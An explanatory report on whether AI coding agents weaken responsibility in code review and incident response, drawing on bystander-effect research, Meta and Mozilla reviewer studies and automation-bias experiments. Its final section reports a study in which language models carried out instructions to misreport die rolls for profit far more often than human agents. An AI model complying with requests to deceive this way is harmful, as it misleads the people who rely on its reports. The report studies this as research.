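# Diffusion of Responsibility in Software Teams That Use AI Coding Agents

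## How a software change is reviewed, merged and run, and where AI agents take part

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person in a group feels less obliged to act because others could act too. It could plausibly occur in software teams, because several people handle each change to a program and any of them may assume that a colleague has looked more closely. AI coding agents add to the number of parties involved. They are programs, built on language models, that edit files, run tests and propose changes to the team by themselves. Some now also review proposals, approve them, or repair the running system when it fails. To judge whether agents weaken anyone's sense of duty, or could strengthen it, one has to know who was responsible for what before they arrived.

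### One change, from request to repair

In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Chidi work for an online shop. Ana asks an agent to raise a retry limit in the service that takes payments. The agent edits 14 files. A review bot, a program that comments on proposed changes, leaves two comments. Ben approves the change after four minutes. At 3 a.m. an alarm wakes Chidi, because the shop has charged customers twice.

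A retry limit is the number of times a program will try again after a request seems to have failed. A payment can seem to fail when the bank has taken the money but the network has lost the confirmation, and the shop's program then tries again. *Because nobody likes being charged twice*, from the payments company Stripe, includes duplicate charges among the results of such failures. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the usual protection, which is a unique key for each payment. The program sends the same key with every attempt, and if the server has already completed that payment, it returns the stored result without charging again. Suppose one of the agent's 14 edits makes the program create a new key for every attempt. A higher retry limit would have been safe with one key per payment, but now each lost confirmation can lead to another charge.

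A software change usually begins as an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a manager, team lead or developer writes the issue, and a manager or lead then assigns it to someone or leaves it in a queue. In open-source projects, anyone may file an issue. Whoever accepts the request into the team's work is accountable for whether it is worth doing.

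The author, traditionally a person, then makes a branch, a separate line of development where edits don't affect anyone else. When the edits are ready, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The pull request shows every line added or removed, along with a title and a summary. A careful author also links to the issue. The author is responsible for making sure that the code works and that other people can understand it. Google, in its published description of its review process, tells authors to be ready to explain their choices.

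Opening the pull request usually starts automated checks, often called continuous integration (CI). These build the software, run its tests and scan for known kinds of fault. They catch what somebody thought to test for, and the team that maintains them is responsible for what they cover. At Ana's shop every check passes because no test simulates a lost confirmation.

Someone other than the author then reviews the change. On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and reviewing code, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. How much an approval means depends on the team. At Google, it means the reviewer affirms that the code does what its author claims and is understandable. Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who considers whether the team can maintain the addition, and from someone qualified in the style of the programming language. One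 person can often give all three approvals, and most changes at Google have a single reviewer, so the company tries to keep changes to about 200 lines. By Google's standard, when Ben approved the change after four minutes, he was affirming that he understood 14 files.

After approval, someone merges the change, which makes it part of the shared code. A team can set conditions for merging. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists several, including a set number of approvals, passing checks and a code owner's consent. Anyone tracing who let a change in needs to know that GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets the conditions, without anyone pressing a button at that moment, and that by default the conditions do not apply to the repository's administrators. In the example, Ana presses the merge button herself.

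Merging also changes who owns the code. Google tells its engineers that once they have checked code in, it "is no longer yours", and that it was the team's proposal all along. This is reasonable because code remains after the people who wrote it leave, but ownership passes from an identifiable author to a group just before customers start using the code.

Deployment puts the merged code into production, the machines that serve customers. Monitoring software then checks for errors and delays and sends an alert, or page, when a measurement crosses a threshold. The team that runs the service is responsible for both deployment and monitoring. Out of hours, that responsibility falls to the on-call engineer, who must respond if the system fails during their shift. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less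 urgent ones. The engineer acknowledges the page, assesses how serious the problem is, tries to fix it and calls in others if necessary. Many teams keep a second engineer on the rota, in some cases to catch pages that the first one misses.

Chidi is responsible for the response but not for the fault, and he may never have seen the change that caused it. He can probably stop the damage by restoring the previous version if he can work out which of the day's changes is to blame. Finding every customer who paid twice will take longer, and he will need help from somebody who understands what the 14 edits did.

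Afterwards the team writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes this as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the steps that should prevent a repeat. Google expects one after any significant failure, and common triggers include data loss and a release rollback by an on-call engineer. The two Google chapters on operations come from the first edition of a handbook that the company has since completely rewritten, partly to take account of AI. Not every team works like Google. Kamalı and colleagues point out that some fast-moving teams keep hardly any gates before a merge, while firms in regulated industries may add security auditors and release managers.

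### The roles an agent can take

An agent can be the author of a change. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that studies a codebase, drafts a plan, edits files on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request. A person can assign it an issue much as they would assign one to a colleague. That person is the requester, and GitHub does not count the requester's approval toward the number a repository requires. A team can also set Copilot to start on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. The nearest thing to a requester is then whoever configured the automation, perhaps months earlier.

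Machine-written changes are older than language models. Google has long used tools that generate the same kind of edit across its whole codebase, and people still review the results. Because Google also reviews the process that generates the edits, it asks these reviewers to raise only concerns specific to their own code. Reviewers can't narrow their checks this way when an agent writes each change afresh, and Ben can infer little about these 14 files from the agent's approval as a tool.

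An agent can also be the reviewer, like the bot in the example. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests that bots wrote, including those from GitHub's own agent. When a bot is the author and the review is requested automatically, GitHub has no licensed person's account to link the review to, so it bills the organisation directly if the organisation allows this (GitHub, 2026).

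When a bot only comments on a change, the decision stays with a person, but GitHub's position on whether a bot can also approve changes has shifted. Its 2025 article *Code review in the age of AI* recalled that the original merge button stayed disabled until at least one other developer had approved. It held the developer who presses "Merge" accountable for code that came partly from a model. In September 2026, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators decide whether to enable it and for which files. Any new edit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. Even with the feature off, Copilot gives an assessment of whether a change is ready, which a hurried reviewer can read before deciding. The 2025 answer still applies as long as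 a person does the merging. If a team combines Copilot's approval with automatic merging, it is harder to say who pressed "Merge", and the best remaining answer may be the administrator who chose the settings.

Finally, an agent can act as the operator and do part of Chidi's job. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its DevOps Agent generally available in March 2026. It sorts and investigates incidents by itself and, according to AWS (2026), guides the team to a resolution. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, can also carry out the repair. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents.

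How much control a person has over the Azure agent depends on a setting. In review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure repair, such as restarting a service, and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, but new incident response plans use autonomous mode by default. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve a proposed action, so an on-call engineer without that role could see the right repair but be unable to authorise it.

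### Responsibility, accountability, blame and liability

"Who was responsible for the double charges?" sounds like one question, and at Ana's shop it has at least four answers.

Responsibility can mean having the duty to see that something is done, or being the one to whom its outcome is ascribed. In the first, forward-looking sense, Ana was responsible before anything went wrong for proposing a sound change, Ben for checking it and Chidi for responding to alarms. Responsibility in the second, backward-looking sense is less clear, because the agent made the harmful edit at Ana's request and Ben approved it.

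Accountability is narrower. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. He wanted a definition he could check against the facts to assess whether European Union institutions were accountable. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal or informal, and they include rewards. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information.

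At the shop, GitHub's record shows that Ben approved the pull request and when. Bovens would call that transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Accountability begins when a manager or people at a postmortem meeting ask Ben what he read in those four minutes, and his answer can have consequences for him. The agent fits this definition of accountability poorly. It can produce an explanation on request, and the team can restrict its permissions, but it has no pay, job or reputation to lose. If an agent takes over Ben's task, the duty to account for how the task was done stays with some person or organisation, or lapses.

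Blame is the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves criticism for it. People can be blamed without a forum questioning them, for instance if colleagues grumble that Chidi was slow. There can also be strong accountability without blame. Google wants its postmortems to be "blameless". They set out the actions that led to a failure but assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who fear punishment hide problems. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer discussed a release they had pushed and immediately reversed, which had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer was responsible for the outage and gave an account of it to a very large forum, and the consequences were applause and two small bonuses from colleagues.

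Legal liability is exposure to a remedy or penalty under the law. Bovens lists civil remedies and penal sanctions among the formal consequences an actor may face, so a court is one of several forums. Customers who paid twice would normally claim against the shop, since it took their money. Whether the shop could recover anything from the agent's supplier would depend on the contract and the jurisdiction. The shop's liability does not settle whether Ben should have read more carefully, because a company can owe every refund even when no employee did anything blameworthy.

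### The question in testable form

The claim that agents "diffuse responsibility" is hard to test because it could refer to a feeling, a gap in the rules or a change in what people do. It is easier to test whether agents make anyone less likely to check a change, understand it or respond when it fails.

Each part has observable signs. For checking, one can ask whether Ben would have spent longer, or found more, if Ana had written the 14 edits herself. A researcher could test understanding by asking Ana the next morning what the payment key does and why it changed. Measures of response include how soon Chidi acknowledges the page and how long he takes to find a colleague who can explain the code. The three don't necessarily change together, since a team might check more because of the bot but understand less.

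Most of the difficulty is in working out what would have happened without agents. People approved each other's work in four minutes long before agents existed, so neither a hasty approval nor a bad night is enough to show that agents made a difference. Writing by hand, Ana might also have changed only one number in one file, and four minutes would have been ample time to review it.

Even a clear drop in checking could have several causes. Ben may have relied on Ana to have read what she sent him, which would be diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense. He may have seen only two comments from the bot and concluded that the code was fine; psychologists call this kind of reliance on a machine automation bias. Or he may have had 30 other pull requests waiting. Requiring a second human approval would not shorten that queue, and if Ben relied on Ana, it would give him another person to rely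 on.

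## Diffusion of responsibility among people

At Ana's shop, Ben may have approved 14 files in four minutes because he assumed that Ana had already read them closely. Psychologists have studied assumptions of this kind since the 1960s, mostly by staging emergencies and counting who helps. There is much less evidence from software teams, and the most useful comes from a randomised trial at Meta and a study of past reviews at Mozilla. Naming one reviewer got changes through sooner at Meta, but the changes that developers sent to a whole group at Mozilla caused fewer bugs.

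### Telling diffusion apart from similar effects

The test for diffusion of responsibility is whether the same person would have acted if nobody else had been available. If a reviewer skims every change, including the ones only he can review, he may be careless or overworked, but responsibility has not diffused.

Bibb Latané and John Darley, the psychologists who began this research, thought that bystanders go through several steps before they help. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* explains that they must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that acting is their own responsibility. Diffusion interferes with that decision. Suppose Ana sends her change to a payments team of six. Ben, a member of the team, opens it, realises that somebody ought to check how the edits affect the payment key, and closes it because any of the other five could do that.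 He would have checked if she had sent it only to him.

Pluralistic ignorance instead leads people to misread the situation. People who are unsure whether something is wrong see that no one else looks alarmed and conclude that all is well. In this version, Ben finds the new payment key odd but sees that two colleagues have opened the change and raised no objection. They were puzzled too, and his silence reassured them. Ben still feels responsible for the review, but he wrongly concludes that the code is fine.

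Evaluation apprehension is the fear of being judged by onlookers, which makes people hold back. Ben is fairly sure that the key is wrong and that he should say so, but he keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish, because the whole company can read the comments and a senior engineer has already praised the change. A larger audience makes this fear worse, just as a larger team makes diffusion worse. But assigning the review to Ben by name, which would reduce diffusion, would not reduce his fear of being judged.

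Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because it is shared. This time Ben and two colleagues all review the change, but each reads less carefully than they would alone because no one will be able to tell whose lapse let a bug through. Social loafing overlaps with diffusion of responsibility, since in both cases other people's presence makes one's own contribution seem less necessary. Researchers usually speak of diffusion when someone might not act at all, and of loafing when people do the work but put less effort into it.

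All of these could result in the same record on GitHub, a change with few comments and a bug that reached customers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to control what each person knows about the others, which is much easier in a laboratory.

### What happens to one person as the group grows

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched from their apartments while an attacker killed Kitty Genovese, and that none had tried to help. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted an experiment by Darley and Latané, published in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They doubted that the neighbours were indifferent, and thought each might have held back because lights and figures in other windows showed that others were watching too.

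To test this, they put New York University students alone in small rooms, where each talked over an intercom about the strains of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening. An assistant sat at the end of the hall, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room.

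| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

This comparison involved 52 women, and the 31% is four students out of 13, so the percentages are imprecise. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, while five of the 13 in the largest group still hadn't when the researchers ended the session after six minutes.

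Because the students were in separate rooms, none could see anyone else looking calm, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance. But the experiment did not isolate a weaker sense of duty from other possible causes. Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people in a group might be slower to help: they share the responsibility, they share any blame, and each can assume that somebody is already helping. The third reason is an assumption about the facts, and it is sometimes reasonable. The students also worried about looking foolish if they overreacted, so evaluation apprehension may have played some part.

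Two lesser-known findings matter for research on software teams. Students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they had never decided against helping but were still making up their minds. Students in the larger groups also said that they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, even though response rates fell as groups grew. So if developers say in a survey that they feel no less responsible on a large team, that would be weak evidence that they behave as they would alone.

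Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. In the 1968 experiment, 16 measures of personality and background barely predicted who would help. Only the size of the students' home towns correlated with how quickly they helped, and one such result in 16 is about what chance would produce. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) nonetheless argue that personality matters, because other bystanders increase a person's distress and some people react to distress by freezing or avoiding the situation. If that explains part of the effect, the effect should be weaker in code review, since few people find a pull request distressing enough to freeze.

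Later experiments confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the effect is smaller than the seizure study might suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) combined 105 estimates of this effect from research between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, if 50% of people would help when alone, about 35% would help when others are present.

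Fischer and colleagues found the effect weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders knew one another. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, as reported by the British Psychological Society, participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with another person present. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. The usual explanation is that people recognise an emergency sooner when the danger is obvious.

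These findings suggest two opposing effects in code review. Colleagues know each other, which should weaken diffusion of responsibility. But most dangerous changes don't look dangerous, which should strengthen it. Ana's request to raise a retry limit, for example, sounded trivial. A situation involving a violent stranger is very different from one involving a payment key, so the findings are a reason to look for diffusion in routine changes rather than evidence that it occurs there.

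Research on social loafing is closer to office work because it concerns effort on a common task. It goes back to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together exerted less force than the sum of their individual efforts. Some of that loss comes from poor coordination, since people do not all pull at the same instant. Social loafing is the rest of the loss, which comes from people trying less hard.

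Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies and found that loafing occurred across many kinds of task and participant. How much people loafed depended especially on whether anyone could evaluate individual contributions, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful the task was, and culture. They explained this with the collective effort model. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, part of an open textbook, the model holds that people reduce their effort in a group when they expect that effort to make little difference.

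A review tool shows only part of a reviewer's contribution. Ben's colleagues can see that he approved the change, but they cannot easily tell whether he followed the payment key through all 14 files or read the summary and scrolled to the end. Karau and Williams's findings suggest that reviewers will be fairly reliable about approving changes and less reliable about reading them, particularly when a colleague they respect is reviewing the same change.

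### What happens to the person who needs help

A victim can be better off in a crowd, and a change better off with a team, even when each person is less likely to act. Suppose that Ben, as the only reviewer, would check the payment key 50% of the time, and that each member of a team of five would check it only 20% of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that none of them checks is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Somebody therefore checks the key about 67% of the time, which is more often than Ben would alone.

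In general, if each of *n* people acts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance rises with group size as long as *p* does not fall too fast as the group grows. In this example, the team would do worse than Ben alone only if each member's chance of checking dropped below about 13%.

Darley and Latané applied the same formula to their own data. With the rates in the table, it gives about an 85% chance that someone would have reported the seizure before the voice cut out, whether one, two or five people were listening. Diffusion cancelled the advantage of having more witnesses, but it did not make a report by that point less likely. The victim would still have waited longer with more people listening. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone listeners had reported it, but nobody in the largest group had.

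Security footage of real conflicts shows a similar pattern. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for instance by calming someone, blocking a blow or pulling an aggressor away. On average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present intervened.

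Someone was also more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.10, so ten more multiplied them by about 2.6. Philpot and colleagues note that this does not test the bystander effect, because they did not compare what one person does alone with what the same person does in company. Their cameras covered city centres with many bars, and the footage had no sound, so they could not count shouted warnings. The study is still good evidence that even if each person is less likely to act in a group, it does not follow that nobody will.

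One reason to be careful about applying this reassuring arithmetic to code review is that it assumes people decide independently, as the students in separate rooms did, and colleagues may not. If all five reviewers trust Ana for the same reason, they will tend to skip the same changes. In the extreme case, somebody checks the key only 20% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would.

An approval can also end the review. On a team that requires one approval, a reviewer who skims a change and approves it removes the reason for anyone else to look, whereas a bystander who walks past a fight leaves others free to intervene. If only the first person to respond reviews the change, and each member reads carefully one time in five, the change has a one-in-five chance of a careful reading no matter how large the team is. Requesting a review from the whole team might therefore make approval almost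 certain without making it more likely that anyone understands the change.

### Team requests and named reviewers in practice

Researchers at Meta looked for earlier work on the bystander effect in code review and found little more than remarks that it might be a problem. Meta was a convenient place to study it because the author of a code change there can ask a whole team for a review instead of choosing a person. Some authors do this because they don't mind who reviews the change, and others because they are changing another team's code and don't know whom to ask. Each member of the team can then think that someone else will probably review it.

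*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in spring 2023 with 12,500 code authors. For half of them, review requests to a team were left unchanged. For the other half, whenever an author listed only a team, software added one named reviewer, picked at random from the three people Meta's recommendation system ranked highest. That system gave most weight to how long candidates had spent reading the author's previous changes and how many reviews they were assigned.

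Time in review fell by 11.6%. This measure includes the hours a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, but not the time its author spends correcting it. One developer objected that naming individual reviewers would take their time away from other reviews, so the researchers checked changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant slowdown. Meta then added a named reviewer to all requests that listed only a team.

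The researchers also wanted to know whether reviews had become quicker because people had stopped reading. To guard against rubber-stamping, or approving a change without a proper look, Meta tracks the total time that reviewers spend looking at each change, which it calls "Eyeball Time". Eyeball Time did not change significantly in the trial (p = 0.37). That is mildly reassuring, but reviewers can spend the same amount of time reading carefully or carelessly, and Rigby and colleagues did not measure defects.

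The random assignment is good evidence that adding a reviewer's name caused the shorter wait. Rigby and colleagues also conclude that the bystander effect is real and that they had counteracted it. They may well be right, but a named reviewer also gets a notification that is harder to overlook and probably knows the author's work, and the team no longer has to work out who should take the request. Any of these could shorten the wait without changing how responsible anybody feels.

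Another Meta feature suggests that attention does matter. A program called Nudgebot finds changes that have waited unusually long for review and messages the reviewers most likely to respond. In Meta's experiment, average time in review across all changes fell by 7%. Because Nudgebot also selected whom to message, the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of a reminder from that of a sense of duty. A trial might separate them by comparing the result of sending every team member a personal message with that of naming one member. It could also vary the size of the team, as Darley and Latané varied the number of people their participants believed were listening.

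Reviews may also be slow because reviewers are overloaded. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, with 28,000 authors, Meta's software ranked less busy candidates higher when an author looked for a reviewer. The top candidate's workload was about 18% lower as a result, but changes did not get through review any faster. This makes it a little less likely that busy reviewers were the whole problem. The evidence is weak, though, because authors could ignore the suggestion and often did when the less busy person lacked the right experience.

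Asking a group for a review can also make sense. In queueing theory, a shared queue is efficient because no task gets stuck behind one busy person while others are free. But studies of real workplaces find that people with their own queues can be faster, because they feel that the tasks are theirs and loaf less. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa et al., 2026) examines which effect is stronger at Mozilla.

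The researchers examined 66,318 changes to Firefox. Authors or automatic rules had sent about a third of these for review only to a group, and nearly two thirds only to individuals. About a quarter of the changes later caused a regression, meaning that something that used to work stopped working. After adjusting for the size of the change, the author's experience and many other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower for group requests. If a change would otherwise have a 25% chance of causing a regression, that would lower the chance to about 19%.

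Group requests took about as long to be accepted as other requests. The statistical model estimated that they were about three and a half hours faster, but the type of request accounted for only 0.04% of the variation the model explained in the time from request to acceptance.

Extra reviews cannot explain the lower number of regressions, because both kinds of request received an average of 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues also looked at the author's expertise, whether the author worked for Mozilla and whether an automatic rule had made the request, but none of these explained the difference. They think the most plausible explanation is that groups choose better reviewers. An author who asks a particular person has to guess who would be good, whereas group members who know the code or take an interest in it can volunteer.

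That would be almost the reverse of the bystander effect. An anonymous crowd has no obvious person to act, but a Firefox team may have a member known for understanding the cookie code. A group request lets that person step in even if the author of the change has never heard of them. Senior developers consulted by the researchers also said that group requests spread the work around and help newcomers who don't yet know whom to ask. On some teams, a member who picks up a change deletes the group request so that nobody else spends time on it. Colleagues can then see that someone is handling the change, which the students in their separate rooms had no way to know about the emergency.

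The Mozilla result is weaker evidence of cause than Meta's because nobody assigned the review requests at random. Developers may take their most delicate changes straight to an expert, in which case individual requests would be associated with more regressions because the changes were harder, even if the reviews were excellent. The model adjusts for a change's size but can't fully measure its difficulty, and it explains only a small part of why some changes cause regressions. Kucera and colleagues also suggest that teams that rarely use group requests may simply be the ones with more regressions.

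Still, both findings could easily be true. Rigby and colleagues measured waiting time, while the important result from Mozilla concerns bugs. A team might take longer to provide a reviewer but provide a better one. The two studies also differed in how individual reviewers were chosen. At Mozilla, an individual request usually goes to whomever the code's author thought of, while Meta's software picked someone with relevant experience and left the team on the request. Meta may therefore have kept some benefit of the group's knowledge while giving one person a clear reason to start the review.

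The results on speed are harder to reconcile, since naming a reviewer made a difference at Meta and almost none at Mozilla. This may be partly because the studies measured time differently. Mozilla's figure runs from the first request to final acceptance and includes any days the author spent on corrections, which Meta's leaves out. The number of times an author revised a change accounted for nearly half of the variation in speed that the Mozilla model explained, so a few hours' delay in finding a reviewer could be hard to detect. Meta's trial is therefore stronger evidence on whether naming a reviewer shortens the wait for review. The only evidence on whether it improves the review is Mozilla's correlation, which favours group requests.

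Neither the Meta study nor the Mozilla study involved agents as authors. Both looked at how responsibility might spread among possible reviewers before one of them takes the job, but Ben had already taken it. If he read less because he assumed that Ana had read the code, responsibility had spread between author and reviewer, which neither study measured. His assumption would usually be safe if Ana had written the 14 files herself, since she could hardly have done so without looking at them. When an agent writes them, she can send him the change without reading any of it.

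## How people share responsibility with a machine

When Ben approved Ana's change, he had two programs to rely on, the agent that wrote it and the review bot. If he skimmed because he assumed that one of them had dealt properly with the payment key, that program affected him the way the other listeners affected participants in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. People in flight simulators overlook things when they have an automated aid. In software, AI review comments change where reviewers look, but experiments haven't shown that the comments cause reviewers to miss more of the serious bugs.

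### Whether a program counts as another bystander

The argument that AI agents diffuse responsibility is that people relax when somebody capable is also on the job, and an agent seems capable, so people are likely to relax when they work with one.

The research behind the first premise studied how people share responsibility with other people. Ben can hardly share duty or blame with a review bot, as Darley and Latané's bystanders could with one another, because nobody will question the bot in a postmortem or think less of it afterwards. But bystanders may also assume that somebody else is already helping, and Ben can make a similar assumption about a bot that seems competent. If the bot has already checked the code, a second check can look like wasted effort to him, even if he fully accepts that he will answer for the approval. A bot could therefore lead people to check less even when they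 feel just as responsible.

Surveys cast doubt on the second premise. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 64.9% initially trusted the AI's work less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving it. The share who would block a change while they still had doubts was 19.4% for human authors and 43.9% for AI.

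*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that this reluctance remains even when the code passes automated checks. It was greatest for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does: 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The paper treats these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned an explanation from a human.

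If reviewers behave as they describe, few review less carefully because an agent seems capable. But people may not recognize what influences them. Darley and Latané's students also said that the other listeners had not affected them. An experiment with a simulated cockpit also shows that people can rely heavily on a machine they consider mediocre.

### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring a system less carefully than one should because one assumes it is working.

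Either can lead to an error of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ben made this error if he overlooked the payment key because neither of the bot's comments mentioned it. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's bad advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Ben would have made this error if the bot had recommended a new key for every attempt and he had told Ana to make that change.

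People also miss things when they have no machine to rely on, so a researcher has to compare the same events with and without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison with 80 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six.

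Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy, and only 59% fits the group's total score.) Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, although instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

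Excessive faith in the aid doesn't fully explain this, because the students underestimated it on average. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, so scepticism helped somewhat, but the group with the aid still missed far more events than the group without it. This weakens the reassurance from the surveys of developers, since a reviewer can distrust AI code in general and still fail to check code where the bot has flagged nothing.

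Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This question is about as close as the cockpit research comes to measuring diffusion of responsibility to a machine. Students who agreed more strongly made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the belief that the aid improved accuracy predicted errors almost as well, and the figures come from only 39 people. The students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

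Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They did better on the 88 events where the aid was right, but on the 12 where it was silent or wrong, they got only about 5.6 right, against about 11.8 for the unaided students. If those 12 events had counted twice as much as the rest, the unaided group would have scored higher. A team deciding whether to use a review bot faces a similar calculation, since one missed payment bug could easily outweigh many misspelt variable names that the bot catches.

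The error rates don't transfer to code. Students had ten seconds to respond to each gauge, and anyone who looked at it could see the problem. A reviewer has more time but can look at a bug without recognising it. The aid took over much of the monitoring, yet students who had it were no better at the joystick task. That is discouraging for teams that hope a bot will free reviewers for harder problems.

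### Making people answer for the result

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to how they performed in a simulated modern cockpit. It should have helped if people check less because they feel less responsible. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but this may simply mean that conscientious pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

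Students responded better to being held accountable than professional pilots did. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer errors. Pilots may respond less because they already expect to answer for a flight, so an experimenter's demand adds little. Software engineers could resemble either group. Ben knows that his name is on the approval, but he may never have had to explain one. Neither experiment had participants judge a colleague's work.

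Adding a second person did not improve performance in another experiment in the NASA report, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, all with the same kind of imperfect aid. Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a journal: teams and solo performers were equally likely to miss events and to follow bad advice.

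The second person helped less than expected. If each of two people misses an event 31% of the time, independently of the other, both should miss it only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. Perhaps both partners relied on the aid, or each relied on the other. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the second student also had other work. While the first flew and pressed all the buttons, the "co-pilot" had to watch for events and solve as many as possible of 75 multiplication problems. A second code reviewer with their own queue is in a similar position, unlike one who sets aside an hour for the change.

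Skitka also varied the training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid's advice made an average of 3.84 commission errors, and those who learned that they must check it made 3.31. Students whose training explained automation bias and the two kinds of error made 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every piece of advice made no difference. Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors, perhaps because an instruction to verify advice is of little use when the aid gives none. Likewise, a reminder to double-check the bot's comments does little to help reviewers find problems the bot didn't comment on.

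### Delegation and dishonesty

A requester who hands work to an agent may also care less about how the agent gets the result. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined an extreme case, in which people could profit from a machine's lies. Participants saw ten die rolls in private, which made cheating easy, and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on.

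Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them, and instructed it by specifying what to report for each possible roll, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
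| By a machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| By a machine with a dial set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let them choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated behaved much like participants in the first. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets them gain from a lie without spelling it out. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules, because such rules make the intent hard to deny.

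Developers, however, usually instruct agents in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for both a human agent and a machine, there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more (p = 0.12). Participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as dishonest. When told to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and three other language models 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they were paid to comply. All four models are old, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

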